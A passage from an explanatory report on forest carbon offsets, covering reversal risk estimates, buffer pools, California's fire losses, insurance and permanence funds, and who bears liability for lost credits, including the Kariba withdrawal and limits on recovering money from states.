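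The most detailed comparison for the United States is *Forest carbon protocols underestimate climate-driven carbon loss risks*, which Wu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. They combined forest inventories with satellite observations and used machine learning to map the chance of a reversal from fire, drought or insects over the next century, according to *Climate Risks Challenge Forest Carbon Offsets* from UC Santa Barbara's Marine Science Institute.

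Fire was the largest climate-dependent threat. In parts of Idaho, southern California, Arizona and New Mexico, the chance of a major loss to fire within 100 years was above 80%. A constant risk of about 1.6% a year would give an 80% chance over 100 years and a 47% chance of at least one such fire within 40 years. Estimates that included future climate change differed significantly from those based on past conditions, so a programme that relies only on old fire records may hold too little in its buffer pool.

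Wu and colleagues then compared their results with the rules of California's carbon market, which covered the Oregon forest that burned in 2021. Co-author Danny Cullenward reports in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *An Empirical Approach to Quantifying Forest Carbon Risks* that natural risks were about four to eight times as large as California assumes. On that basis, a project that set aside 5% for natural risks would need to set aside 20% to 40%.

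The multiple describes 100 years of risk in the United States, so it does not show that every forest needs a much larger reserve, and a programme in the Congo Basin cannot use it to set its own. Risk also differs greatly between regions of the United States. A uniform rate makes owners of safer forests cover losses from riskier ones, and it gives developers no reason to avoid land that is likely to burn.

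### The Paris Agreement market's draft risk tool

The UN has proposed using the same method in its Article 6.4 carbon market. An expert panel released a draft, UNFCCC's *Reversal Risk Assessment*, for public comment in 2026. The panel had looked for the data and methods behind other programmes' natural-risk scores but found none set out explicitly.

The panel's own estimate begins with the carbon stored in each square of a global grid, with squares 8 km across. Satellite records show how often disturbances have cleared the forest in each square. The panel takes the share of carbon that each disturbance destroys from published studies, with separate estimates for tropical and cooler regions. It projects future growth and losses, then averages the squares across a province, a country or a group of countries, giving more weight to squares with more carbon. The result is the share of credited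 carbon that natural causes are likely to release over 100 years.

The severity of past disturbances is uncertain, so the panel's researchers ran nine versions of the calculation under each of two climate scenarios. The two scenarios gave similar results, and the panel chose a central version under the one with lower emissions. The panel gives no discount for fire prevention because it found no example of a measure that reduced natural risk across an entire jurisdiction, but Verra lets a project cut its fire score by up to three quarters.

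These figures are easier to check than a scorecard, since anybody can follow the calculation and dispute a step. They do not independently confirm the US study, because Cullenward sits on the panel and the draft applies the method he and his co-authors developed. Regional averages could also hide a valley that burns far more often than the land around it.

That is less of a problem for the only activities the draft covers so far, which reduce the burning of wood that forests cannot replace, mainly through cleaner cookstoves. The wood a household no longer burns would have come from a region rather than an identifiable plot. The panel expects these projects not to monitor reversals, and the programme would cancel their buffer credits immediately. This amounts to an upfront deduction, so a wrong estimate could not exhaust the shared pool.

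A forest project would keep its credits in the pool and draw on them after a fire, so the choice between a central and a cautious estimate of risk would matter more. The Supervisory Body, which governs the market, has not yet decided how likely the pool must be to cover its losses. The panel is preparing a forestry version and may replace the regional averages with assessments of particular sites.

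Comments on the current draft closed on 24 July 2026. The panel still has to consider the responses and recommend a revised version to the Supervisory Body. The forestry version will need a separate consultation.

### Why political risk is harder to score

Under the draft, a project's total set-aside is the sum of its natural risk and its human risk. Human risks include bankruptcy, rising land prices, war and changes in the law. The panel found no peer-reviewed study that gave a clear basis for predicting losses from these causes or for estimating how much a precaution would reduce them. It left the values open and asked the public how to determine them.

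Political risk is harder to estimate than fire risk. Researchers can count past fires across thousands of forests and adjust for a warmer climate, but they have far fewer changes of government to learn from, and the next government may have little in common with the last. A single law can also open every protected forest in a country to clearing at once, so adding more forests from the same country does little to spread that risk.

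Losses caused by people, unlike those caused by lightning, also depend on the payment. If the price of beef rises and the payment no longer matches what ranching would earn, an owner is more likely to clear the forest. An estimate made when beef was cheap may therefore be wrong within a few years, even if every figure was accurate at the time.

Adding the natural and human risks together slightly overstates the total loss if the two are independent. If each would destroy 20% of the carbon, the combined loss would be 36% rather than 40%, because some of the same carbon would be lost to both. But if a government collapses, firefighting and protection against illegal clearing may fail together. The pool would then face both kinds of loss at once, and a calculation that assumes independence would understate how bad the worst years could be. The panel has asked whether it should combine the risks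 differently.

Verra scores political risk by averaging the World Bank's six governance indicators, which run from −2.5 to 2.5, over five years. It adds 6 points to a project's risk score in the worst-governed countries. It subtracts 2 points if the country has both a recent Paris Agreement pledge that includes land use and an active climate plan that covers the project.

The five-year average makes the score slow to react. Suppose a country has had a governance score of 0 for years, which adds 2 points, and a coup then lowers its yearly score to −1. After one year the average is −0.2, and the project still gets 2 points. It gets 4 points after the second year and the maximum of 6 only after the fourth, by which time the new government could have cleared much of the forest.

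Verra's scorecard also assigns points for past government interference with land. A project receives 10 points if the government has expropriated at least a tenth of its area in the past 20 years, and 5 if the government has cancelled land titles or otherwise changed land rights in the jurisdiction. Because these criteria rely on past actions, they cannot identify a government that is about to interfere for the first time.

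Who scores the risk matters more when there are few data to check the score against. Under Verra's rules, the developer proposes the score and gets more credits to sell if it is low. An auditor can confirm that a climate plan exists or that meetings with residents took place, but cannot check whether the next president will honour a protected area. Under FCPF's rules, the World Bank decides the final percentage, so the decision is not made by the party selling the credits, although much of the evidence still comes from the country being scored.

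Programmes, too, have reasons to keep risk scores low. The UN panel notes that setting aside too many credits makes credits more expensive to produce and may discourage projects, while setting aside too few can leave the pool unable to cover its losses. Programmes lose projects as soon as developers decide not to join, but a shortfall in the pool may not appear for decades, after the developers have sold their credits and spent the money.

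Even a poorly calibrated score can do some good by rewarding a government for settling land disputes or a project for building firebreaks. FCPF reassesses its programmes after each reporting period and can return credits to a country whose risks have fallen. But those credits are safe to release only if the country's forests are really less likely to be lost, which a better rating for its institutions cannot establish.

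## Setting up and running a buffer pool

A programme uses a risk score to set the share of a forest's credits that it holds back. It also needs rules for using those credits and for handling any that remain when the obligations on the forest end.

### From deposit to cancellation

A forest project deposits credits in the buffer pool each time it earns them. ACR, a US carbon registry, requires developers to repeat their risk analysis before every issuance and deposit the resulting number of credits in an account that ACR controls. Gupton and colleagues cite estimates that buffer pools hold 10% to 20% of the credits that programmes generate.

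A forest project can draw more credits from the pool than it deposited. If it has deposited 20,000 credits and a fire reverses 60,000, other projects' deposits cover the remaining 40,000. In California's pool, credits collected for one kind of risk can also cover losses from another, so credits set aside for insect damage can be used after a fire.

ACR's buffer pool also accepts credits from projects that destroy refrigerants or capture landfill gas. Fire cannot reverse those emission reductions, so these credits remain backed even if many forests burn in the same year.

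Somebody has to measure each loss, and only a net loss counts as a reversal. A small fire may not count if growth elsewhere in the forest makes up for it. ACR gives this as one reason why none of the nearly 80 land projects in its own portfolio had needed compensation from its pool. That record leaves out projects that ACR registered for California's market, including three that had large fires, because those projects rely on California's pool.

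In California, the project's operator surveys the damage and an independent verifier checks the result. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which runs the market, then retires one buffer credit for each tonne lost, up to the number of credits the project has received. The credits that companies bought stay valid, and their holders do not have to do anything.

A programme may return buffer credits to a forest whose risk has fallen, as the Forest Carbon Partnership Facility does for countries. This rewards prevention, but once the owner sells the returned credits, the pool must cover more credits with a smaller reserve. ACR does not return buffer credits, and if a loss exceeds everything a project has deposited, ACR requires the project to make an additional contribution.

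When a project's crediting period ends, ACR cancels credits equal to the project's unused deposits rather than returning the deposits to the owner. This compensates for possible later losses, since the forest can still burn after monitoring stops. If a project received 100,000 credits and 20,000 of its deposits remain, cancelling them makes up for the first 20,000 tonnes that escape. Gupton and colleagues point out that once the guaranteed period is over, a standards body no longer has to monitor the forest or replace credits, so a buyer who wants longer protection must arrange it.

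### Why pools exclude losses the owner chose

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears the losses. Suppose a landowner has received 100,000 credits, deposited 20,000 in the pool and sold 80,000. Timber prices then rise, and felling the whole forest would earn $500,000 more than keeping it. If the owner had to replace the sold credits at $10 each, they would pay $800,000 and end up $300,000 worse off by felling, but they would gain $500,000 if the pool replaced the credits instead.

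A larger deposit into the buffer pool would not remove the temptation to log. Where a programme gives no refunds, the owner loses the deposit even if the trees stay standing. High timber prices would also tempt every owner in the pool at once. Landowners who already planned to log would have the strongest reason to join.

ACR follows the usual rule that the buffer pool covers only unintentional losses, and owners must replace credits lost intentionally. Leaving early counts as intentional, so an owner who stops monitoring before the 40-year minimum term ends must replace every credit the project has received.

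This rule still leaves some moral hazard, because an owner who neglects firebreaks makes a covered loss more likely. Programmes can respond by adjusting the size of the deposit. California collects between 2% and 4% of a project's credits for fire risk, with lower rates for owners who actively manage that risk.

An owner may also log the forest and then go bankrupt, leaving nobody to replace the credits. California collects between 1% and 9% for financial and management risks, including bankruptcy and excessive logging. Badgley and colleagues (2022), in *California’s forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*, doubt that this is enough. They cite an analysis in which companies with the best credit rating had about a 20% chance of defaulting within 100 years, and companies with a middling BBB rating about 60%. A bankrupt owner's forest may survive under a new owner, so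 these default rates are not estimates of carbon loss. But California does not consider an owner's creditworthiness when setting the contribution.

### What pooling can and cannot do

In an invented example, ten programmes each have one million credits to cover and place 20% of them in a shared pool, which then holds two million. Each programme has a 5% chance per decade of losing all its carbon.

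The chance that a given programme survives four decades is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%, so the chance that it is lost within 40 years is about 18.5%. Across ten programmes the expected loss is 1.85 million credits, slightly less than the pool holds.

The pool can cover two lost programmes but not three. Although it is larger than the expected loss, if losses are independent there is about a 28% chance that three or more programmes are lost and the pool falls short.

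If one cause would destroy all ten forests together, the expected loss is still 1.85 million, but there is an 81.5% chance of losing nothing and an 18.5% chance of losing all ten million. If the forests are destroyed, the programme cancels its two million buffer credits, and the eight million credits it sold are no longer backed by stored carbon.

The table shows how often the pool falls short over 40 years with different set-asides. The third column gives the results when the same ten million credits are split among 100 smaller programmes.

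| Set-aside | Ten independent programmes | 100 independent programmes | All lost together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 30% | 18.5% |
| 30% | 10% | 0.2% | 18.5% |
| 40% | 2% | Almost zero | 18.5% |

With a set-aside of 20%, adding more programmes does not make failure rarer, because the reserve is barely larger than the expected loss, but it does reduce the average shortfall, when there is one, from about 1.45 million credits to about 300,000. With a set-aside of 30%, spreading the risk over 100 programmes makes failure very unlikely. Neither change reduces the chance of failure if all the forests share one cause of loss.

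Real pools lie between these extremes. Fires in Oregon and Alaska may be largely unrelated, but a hot, dry summer can lead to fires in several forests across the western United States.

### California's fire losses

California's pool is supposed to back forest credits for 100 years. By early January 2022, forest projects had contributed 31.0 million credits to it, or 13.4% of the 231.5 million issued. Badgley and colleagues tested whether this was enough by assuming no new forests joined and comparing the losses from each risk with the credits collected for it.

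Badgley and colleagues overlaid maps of fires on maps of the projects and found six projects with significant fires. CARB had verified the losses at two of them and retired 1.1 million buffer credits. For the other four, they estimated how much carbon the trees held just before the fire and what share of the trees had died. They based that share on satellite-based maps from the US Forest Service for two projects and on death rates from earlier fires in similar forests for the other two. They then subtracted the carbon that would remain in long-lasting products made from salvaged wood.

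In less than a decade, the six projects had lost between 5.7 and 6.8 million credits, or 95% to 114% of what the pool had collected to cover a century of fires. The range reflects different assumptions about how many trees died and how much wood owners salvaged, and is not a statistical margin of error.

Badgley and colleagues also examined sudden oak death, a disease that kills tanoak, a tree that grows along the California and Oregon coast. Twenty projects held 14.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in living tanoaks. If half the tanoak in the ten cooler projects died, the pool would lose 4.7 million credits, or 82% of its reserve for all diseases and insects. If 80% died in all twenty projects, it would lose 9.1 million, or 159% of that reserve. These were scenarios, and CARB had not yet verified any reversal from disease.

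A shortage in one part of the pool would matter less if another part had a surplus, but Badgley and colleagues found no sign of one. The Climate Trust, a non-profit that develops carbon projects, had argued that adding forests in places less prone to fire, such as coastal Alaska, could help refill the pool. Badgley and colleagues replied that adding forests also adds credits that the pool must cover. A project that deposits 15% of its credits and is likely to lose 5% leaves some to cover other projects' losses, but one that is likely to lose 20% makes the shortage worse. To support its argument, The Climate Trust would therefore need to estimate all the risks the added forests face, not just fire.

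The pool is also more exposed to losses than its deposit percentages suggest. Most California projects earn credits only for carbon above a baseline, but a loss from any of their trees can count as a reversal. If a forest holds 400 tonnes of carbon and has earned credits for the 100 tonnes above its baseline, a fire that releases 100 tonnes, a quarter of the total, reverses all 100 credits. In a sample of 74 projects, deposits equalled 16.8% of the credits but only 4.5% of the carbon in the forests. The pool has to be large enough to cover the losses that count under this strict rule.

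Later reports put the fire losses higher. Badgley (2023) listed them by project that August in *Another buffer pool update*. For Colville, in Washington State, the table uses his newer figure from *Nearly a third of California’s forest offset buffer pool has gone up in smoke*, published that November.

| Project | Credits lost (millions) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity | 0.85 | CARB's verified figure |
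| Eddie Ranch | 0.28 | CARB's verified figure |
| Montesol | 0.21 | CARB's verified figure |
| Colville | 5.50 | Project reports |
| Klamath East | 1.14 | Project report |
| Warm Springs | 2.68 | Press report of possible termination |
| Total | 10.66 | |

Colville had reported three reversals in a row, the last of 1.79 million tonnes. Klamath East is the Green Diamond project that burned in Oregon in 2021, and Oregon Public Broadcasting reported that the project would end.

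The figure for Warm Springs, also in Oregon, is the least certain. *Carbon offsets burning* (Herbert, Stapp and colleagues, 2020) first estimated its loss at 0.96 million credits, based on satellite data showing that 72% of the project had burned and an assumption that half the carbon in the burned area was lost. The 2022 study raised the minimum to 1.38 million. The 2.68 million in the table is every credit the project had received, which the pool would have to cover in full if the project ended. Using 1.38 million instead, the total for the six projects would be about 9.4 million, still well above the 6.6 million that Badgley estimates the pool had collected for fire.

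By November 2023, the pool had received just over 33.5 million credits over the programme's history. Subtracting all the fire losses in the table leaves about 22.8 million. The pool could still cover its known losses, but only by using credits it had collected for disease, bankruptcy and other risks. In a simple simulation by Herbert and colleagues, fires could use up the pool by 2100 if a project the size of Warm Springs burned every four years and lost half its carbon.

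Anderegg told Washington State that total contributions to a buffer pool would probably have to exceed 30% in many regions.

### California's new rules

By late 2023 CARB had announced that it would reform the pool. CARB's latest amendments took effect on 1 September 2026, according to its *California Cap on Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Market-Based Compliance Mechanisms Regulation* (2026). They change how owners report and prove a loss, but not the forest protocol, which sets the deposit percentages. The Climate Action Reserve notes that CARB must finish reviewing its offset protocols by January 2029.

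Owners now have two months to report a possible reversal, up from 30 days, and 30 months to have the loss verified, up from 23. The clock starts on the discovery date, which may be earlier than owners would like. For a fire, that date depends on outside reports of when the fire ended. For slower damage, it can be no later than the end of the reporting period. The pool covers the loss only if the owner can show in which period it occurred. CARB's *Appendix 5*, its response to public comments, explains that owners can use dated satellite images or field records and do not need a full forest survey every year.

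Developers objected to these rules. New Forests (2026), an investment manager with 21 forest projects in California's market, warned that the time limit could start before surveyors can safely enter a burned forest, and that outside reports may not match actual conditions there. It also pointed to a shortage of accredited verifiers, especially after large fires. Anew Climate, whose projects have generated over 28 million credits, asked CARB to postpone the changes and said it would reconsider investing in new forest projects.

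CARB replied that the longer deadlines already allow for difficult cases. If an owner reports a loss years later, a verifier may no longer be able to tell what killed the trees. CARB clarified what evidence owners can use for some wildfires and confirmed that ordinary tree deaths are not reversals, but it kept the discovery rule.

CARB has the stronger argument on this point. If a pool covers only unintentional losses, its operator has to establish what caused them, or owners could use the pool to cover losses from poor management. One commenter described landowners whose forests gained carbon every year but whose accounts still showed reversals, partly because of poorly modelled baselines. Better evidence can keep such losses out of the pool, but it doesn't add credits for the fires that the pool does cover.

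Another change, to how offsets count under California's emissions cap, may do more to limit the damage from a failed credit. Legislation from September 2025 led CARB to make this change, according to ICAP's *California Air Resources Board adopts regulatory updates to the Cap-and-Invest Program* (2026). New Forests describes a process that removes emission allowances from circulation when companies use offsets. If CARB removes one allowance for each offset, a reversal can no longer push the companies' total emissions above the cap, even if the buffer pool is empty. The reversal would still release carbon from the forest into the atmosphere.

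### Insurance and permanence funds

A developer could instead insure the credits or pay into a permanence fund, which invests the money and uses it to replace credits after a loss. Either option would let the developer sell credits that a buffer pool would hold back. Verra began a three-year pilot of both options in December 2025.

Verra's *VCS Program Durability Pilot to Address Non-permanence Risk* requires that an insurance policy or fund be able to pay out once Verra confirms a reversal and gives notice. The developer pays the insurance premiums, and the insurer covers the loss. The policy must be renewable, last at least three years and cover the total number or value of the credits issued while it is in force. A fund, which developers, buyers or other companies can run, charges a fee on each credit. An independent financial institution must confirm that the fund can afford to cover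 a reversal.

If an insurer or fund pays compensation in money, the developer must use it to buy replacement credits and cancel them. Until then, Verra marks the affected credits as reversed, and their holders cannot sell or use them. Buyers therefore have a direct interest in whether the insurer pays, whereas a buffer pool normally replaces lost credits without involving buyers. If the insurance or fund falls short, the developer must make up the difference, and Verra issues no more credits to the project until the reversal is covered.

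A project can use both systems over its lifetime. Verra gives the example of a project that has received 1,000 credits under the buffer pool and 500 under insurance. If it then loses 250 tonnes, the pool cancels 167 credits, and the developer cancels 83 replacement credits, which the insurance should cover.

A developer who must replace credits is exposed to price changes if the insurance policy pays a fixed sum. A policy covering 100,000 credits at $10 each would pay $1 million, which would buy only about 66,700 replacements if the price rose to $15. Insurance that pays in credits avoids this shortfall, and Gupton and colleagues report that some insurers offer it.

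A bigger problem is that insurance policies are too short. Verra requires most projects to last at least 40 years, while private carbon insurance typically lasts one to five. An insurer can raise its price or refuse to renew as fires become more common, just when a project most needs cover. Government-backed insurance could last longer, but taxpayers would bear part of the risk.

Insurance does not eliminate moral hazard either. According to Gupton and colleagues, insurers generally limit a developer's cover to unavoidable losses. Buyers and standards bodies may be able to insure avoidable losses too, because they do not manage the forest and cannot decide to log it.

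Parametric insurance pays when a measurement such as rainfall crosses an agreed threshold, so it could pay before any carbon escapes. A developer could use the money to protect the forest. But a drought might trigger payment without causing a reversal, or a fire might cause a reversal without a drought to trigger payment. In 2026, Gupton and colleagues knew of no such policy in carbon markets.

A permanence fund can outlast any single policy, but it needs time to grow. Suppose a project with 100,000 credits pays $1 per credit into a fund that earns 3% a year after inflation. The initial $100,000 grows to about $116,000 after five years and $326,000 after 40. At a constant price of $10 per credit, the fund could replace about 11,600 credits after five years and 32,600 after 40. If the price has doubled by year 40, it could replace only 16,300. A buffer deposit of 10,000 credits, also worth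 $100,000 at the start, would cover 10,000 tonnes at any date and price.

The fund is therefore better suited to late losses than early ones, as long as its investments keep up with credit prices. Gupton and colleagues suggest that a fund could buy short-term insurance when risk is high and keep most of its money invested.

Verra has not yet decided whether to keep either option after the pilot. If it drops both, projects can join the buffer pool without making deposits for the pilot years, but the pool will not cover the credits they earned in those years. A developer whose three-year insurance policy has expired could still have to replace those credits after a fire, without cover from an insurer or the pool.

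## Assigning liability and recovering payments

Buffer pools and insurers cover only the losses their rules allow, and only while they have credits or money left. Someone must bear the rest, whether that is the landowner or project developer, the programme that issued the credits, the buyer who relied on them, or the government of the country where the forest stood.

### Who can bear a loss

Suppose an owner sells 100,000 credits at $10 each and then fells the forest. Credits now cost $12.50 each. Keeping the trees would have earned the owner another 20,000 credits. The owner also deposited $200,000 with a bank as security, which the bank still holds. A contract could impose any of four penalties.

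| Penalty | Cost to the owner | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the credits | $1.25 million | An insolvent owner cannot buy them |
| Repay the money | $1 million, plus any interest | Without interest, it buys only 80,000 replacements |
| Give up later credits | $250,000 | An owner who planned to leave anyway loses nothing |
| Forfeit the deposit | $200,000 | It covers only a fifth of the money paid |

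Owners decide whether to fell trees, so making them liable for losses gives them a reason not to. But a company that runs a single project may have little money left by the time the trees are felled. The Clean Development Mechanism made buyers liable instead. This gave them a reason to avoid risky forests, but few wanted credits on those terms. A programme can promise to cover losses itself, but its funds may be small compared with the value of the credits it has issued.

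Governments usually outlast companies and control the laws that protect forests, but they are also the hardest parties to force to pay. A government can cover a loss by giving up later credits or by using emissions savings from elsewhere in the country.

### Replacement duties and clawbacks

A replacement duty requires the recipient to supply credits, while a clawback requires it to return money. UNFCCC's *Requirements for activities involving removals under the Article 6.4 mechanism*, adopted in October 2024, imposes a replacement duty by making a project's participants "fully liable for replenishing" the buffer pool after an avoidable reversal. Credits in the pool are cancelled straight away, so buyers do not have to wait, and the participants then owe the pool the same number and type. The standard advises participants to insure against this debt but does not require it.

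The US Conservation Reserve Program pays farmers to take land out of production, usually for 10 to 15 years. Under the federal statute, a farmer whose breach is serious enough to end the contract forfeits future payments and must refund past ones with interest. For lesser breaches, the government can accept a smaller refund or adjust the payments.

A refund may satisfy a donor, who can spend the money on another forest, but it does not restore an offset. The power company that bought the credit has already emitted its tonne, and somebody must still offset it. Programmes that sell offsets therefore rely on requiring forest owners to replace lost credits, which also leaves the owners to bear any rise in the price of credits.

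### How the Article 6.4 market enforces its duty

The reversals standard that UNFCCC adopted in October 2025 gives people who write crediting methods rules for measuring and classifying a loss. At the same meeting, the market's Supervisory Body agreed on what participants must do about a loss and asked its staff to add these terms to the rules for projects. The terms are in UNFCCC's *Elements related to non-permanence and reversals for inclusion in relevant regulatory documents*.

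An owner who learns of a fire has 30 days to report it. The registry then stops anyone from issuing, transferring or retiring the project's credits. The owner has 90 days from the end of the fire to assess whether it caused a reversal, and a year to submit a verified measurement if it did. That measurement must use the top of the 90% confidence interval. If the best estimate is 50,000 tonnes and the interval runs from 40,000 to 60,000, the owner reports 60,000.

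Owners must also report every March on whether any losses occurred in the previous year. If the report is late, the owner receives a notice and has 90 days to respond. If the owner doesn't respond, the market treats every credit the project has ever received as lost through an avoidable reversal, so the owner owes as many credits as if they had felled the whole forest. This rule prevents owners from hiding a loss by not looking for it.

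As with the Oregon fire, the owner does not have to replace carbon lost below the baseline, but the project earns nothing more until the forest grows back above that level.

If the participants go bankrupt and cannot refill the pool, other projects' deposits absorb the loss.

### Monitoring after the last credit, and ways out

Once a project stops earning credits, its participants must go on monitoring the forest and submit a report at least every one to five years, depending on the crediting method. Each method will also propose how long this lasts, subject to the Supervisory Body's approval. Participants can end their obligations in three other ways:

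- They can cancel enough credits to cover everything the project was ever issued for carbon at risk.
- They can transfer the obligations to an insurer or guarantor, once the Supervisory Body has decided how much cover is sufficient.
- After a minimum period, they can show that the remaining carbon faces a negligible risk for at least the next 100 years. If the Supervisory Body rejects the evidence, they must wait three years before trying again.

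Few forests are likely to pass the negligible-risk test. The UNFCCC has not yet set the threshold, but if it were a 5% loss over a century, a forest could lose only about 0.05% of its carbon a year on average. A forest with a 1% yearly chance of a fire that destroys half its carbon would lose about ten times that on average, before any regrowth.

Earlier drafts would have required indefinite monitoring wherever the risk of reversal was material. *From Crisis to Compromise* (Tran, 2025) reports that many commenters called this impractical and that the Supervisory Body removed the requirement. Tran works for the American Forest Foundation, which develops forest projects for small landowners and so had an interest in the outcome. The objection is still reasonable, since a family cannot put a price on an obligation with no end date. But the adopted text does not set an end date either. It leaves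 that to crediting methods, so how long forest owners are liable will depend on the method they use.

### How long obligations last

Other programmes fix the period in advance. The Climate Action Reserve shortened its commitment from 100 years to 40 in 2026, matching ACR and Verra.

| Programme or rule | How long somebody must answer for reversals |
|---|---|
| California's carbon market | 100 years |
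| Climate Action Reserve | 40 years, previously 100 |
| ACR | At least 40 years |
| Verra | At least 40 years for most projects |
| ICVCM's condition for high-forest jurisdictions under TREES | 20 years from the start of the first crediting period |
| FCPF programmes whose credits airlines can use | Until 31 December 2040 |
| Article 6.4 market | Set by each crediting method |

A shorter commitment should attract more owners, because few people want to bind their grandchildren, but it leaves more of the risk of carbon loss uncovered. In the example above, the forest's expected loss is 18% over 40 years and 39% over 100, so more than half the loss expected over a century would come after a 40-year commitment ended. Owners could also log at that point without owing anything.

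The change may take a long time to apply to every forest. In a form filed with ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, the Reserve says that projects already listed under an earlier version of a protocol can keep using that version for the rest of their crediting period. Neighbouring forest projects could therefore have different obligations for credits that buyers treat as identical.

ICVCM's 20-year requirement runs from the start of the first crediting period, so a credit issued in year 2 has 18 years of guaranteed cover, while one issued in year 15 has five unless the jurisdiction stays longer. The requirement still fills the gap that the Oeko-Institut had pointed out in TREES. Without a minimum period of participation, a jurisdiction can sell its credits in good years and leave when clearing picks up, which is when buyers most need it to keep reporting.

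The World Bank faces the opposite problem, because its programme, the FCPF, is ending while airlines may still rely on the credits. International aviation's offsetting scheme requires somebody to manage reversals until at least the end of 2037. An agreement signed in April 2026 requires FCPF countries that issue credits for airlines to move to ART by the end of their crediting periods, according to ICAO's *CORSIA Eligible Emissions Unit Programme Change Notification Form*. Monitoring and independent verification then continue until 31 December 2040.

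The World Bank's registry cancels a share of the pooled buffer credits in proportion to the credits issued for airlines, and ART reissues the cancelled buffer credits in its own pool. If 40% of a country's credits were eligible for airlines, 40% of its buffer credits would move to ART's pool.

Each country must sign an undertaking to make this transfer before any of its credits can receive the airline label. The timing is good because the country still wants something from the World Bank when it signs. By 2039 it will have sold its credits, and only its promise and its hope of future business will keep it reporting.

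### What the host country bears anyway

A buffer pool can compensate the buyer for a reversal without compensating the host country. FAO points out that the loss still appears in the host's national accounts, which it uses to show whether it has met its climate targets.

Suppose a country's target allows it to emit 100 million tonnes a year. Protecting its forests cuts its emissions to 90 million, and it sells 8 million credits abroad. Under the Paris Agreement's accounting rules, it must add those 8 million tonnes back to its total, bringing it to 98 million, so that the country and the buyers do not both count the same saving.

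Some years later, a fire releases 8 million tonnes. The pool cancels 8 million credits and the buyers keep their offsets, but the country's accounts now show an extra 8 million tonnes of emissions. The country has to cut that much elsewhere or move further from its target, even though it sold the original saving.

This gives a government a reason to protect its forests whether or not it has signed a contract. But the Paris Agreement imposes no fine for missing a target, so the reason is only as strong as the government's commitment to meeting its own.

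Under the Article 6.4 rules, a host country must approve any third party that takes over monitoring from a project's participants, but neither the standard nor the accompanying terms require the host to replace lost credits. A reversal caused by a change in the law can count as unavoidable, in which case the government that changed the law owes the market nothing, and other projects, possibly in other countries, cover the loss.

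The UNFCCC has also put off deciding whether credits placed in the buffer count as transferred abroad. If they do not, a host country could keep counting those tonnes toward its own target after the pool had used them to cover a foreign buyer's loss, and two countries would then claim the same saving.

### When a project leaves: Kariba

The Kariba forest project in Zimbabwe shows how hard it is to collect from a developer that has left. Verra suspended the project in October 2023 after serious allegations in the *New Yorker*. Its developer, Carbon Green Investments, withdrew it from the registry the following year. Energy Connects' *Big Carbon-Offsets Project to Be Withdrawn From Key Ledger* reported that the company blamed slow communication and loss of access to its accounts.

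By then Verra had verified about 42 million tonnes of savings. It had issued 26.8 million of these as credits that buyers could use and placed 5.0 million in the buffer pool. It had not yet turned the other 10.1 million into credits, and later said it would remove them permanently.

Verra's review, published in September 2025, dealt with two separate liabilities, one of which was for possible reversals. Because nobody was reporting on the forest any longer, Verra assumed some of the carbon might have been released. It said it would immediately cancel all 5,049,473 credits Kariba had placed in the pool, although it would normally wait for a confirmed loss. Verra also plans to keep checking the area for clearing and to cancel other projects' buffer credits if Kariba's losses exceed its deposits.

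The other debt was for savings that had never happened. Kariba's baseline relied on a forecast of forest clearing in a similar area nearby, but clearing there was much slower than forecast. Verra concluded that 15.2 million of the 26.8 million credits were excess. These were not reversals, because a reversal is the loss of a saving that was actually made. But the cancelled buffer credits came from the same project and were probably inflated too. If they were inflated to the same degree, only about 2.2 million of the 5.0 million represented real savings.

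Verra normally recovers excess credits by issuing fewer to the project later. Kariba's withdrawal made that impossible, so Verra asked Carbon Green Investments to buy and cancel replacement credits from other projects. It also invited holders of the 4.9 million excess credits still in circulation to cancel them. The remaining 10.3 million had already been used, and Verra continues to treat them as valid.

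Badgley, Allen and Chay (2025), in *Verra doesn't have a good solution for excess crediting*, estimate that replacing the used credits would cost about $37 million, even at $3.60 each, the price of the lowest-rated forest credits. Verra had less than $24 million in net assets at the start of 2025. Its buffer pool held 72 million credits, enough to replace the used ones, but doing so would have taken 14% of the pool to correct a forecasting error and left fewer credits to cover fires. Verra says that the pool covers reversals, while developers compensate for excess credits.

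South Pole, which had sold many of Kariba's credits, agreed to cancel 2.5 million. Badgley and colleagues saw little reason to expect Kariba's developer to repay the excess credits. They argue that Verra's rules give other developers an incentive to leave without repaying, because a developer that learns its project has received too many credits can either stay and repay them or leave and save the cost of staff and audits.

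Verra did not get proof of wrongdoing, and such proof would not necessarily have made the debt easier to collect. According to South Pole, auditors who revisited their work on hunting, finances and payments to local people found no evidence of a breach. The size of the debt is also open to dispute. NewsDay's *Carbon Cover Up*, published in Zimbabwe, criticised Verra for not showing how it calculated its figures. To collect from an unwilling developer, a programme needs a figure that a court or arbitrator would accept.

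The Article 6.4 terms are stricter about withdrawal. A developer who asks to withdraw must cancel as many credits as the project has put on the market, and the registry also cancels the project's buffer deposits. Under those terms, Kariba's developer would have had to cancel 26.8 million credits, worth about $97 million at $3.60 each. This removes the reward for withdrawing in an orderly way, but a developer can still stop responding instead. The pool would then have to cancel as many credits as the project had ever received. For a project of Kariba's size, that would take 26.8 million credits from other projects' deposits, more than a third of a pool as large as Verra's.

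### Why clawbacks against states are weak

A state cannot go out of business as a developer can, which removes one risk to a clawback. The main legal obstacle is sovereign immunity, the rule that one country's courts generally cannot judge another country's government. A contract can overcome part of this obstacle, because states can waive their immunity and US and British law let courts hear many disputes over a foreign state's commercial dealings. Collecting a judgment is harder than winning one, because the law largely protects embassies, warships and central bank reserves from seizure.

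After Argentina defaulted on its bonds in 2001, some creditors refused a settlement and won judgments in New York. In 2012 they had an Argentine naval training ship detained in Ghana, until an international tribunal ordered its release. They were paid only in 2016, after a US court had barred Argentina from paying its other bondholders unless it paid them too. The court had power over Argentina because it could block payments Argentina wanted to make, and the creditors were investment funds with large claims that could litigate for years.

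A forest donor is in a weaker position. By the time a forest is cleared, the recipient may have spent the money on rangers, schools or village grants, so a refund would have to come out of the current budget. A new government, which may have campaigned against the deal, is still legally bound by its predecessor's contract, but its ministers did not spend the money and may gain votes by refusing to return it. The donor would be suing a poor country over money meant to help it, and may need that country's cooperation on trade or migration.

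Weak enforcement changes what a state stands to gain from breaking its word. Let V be what it would earn by clearing the forest, R the sum it would have to repay and q the chance that the donor actually collects. Leaving aside its reputation and any later payments, the state gains from clearing when

V > q × R.

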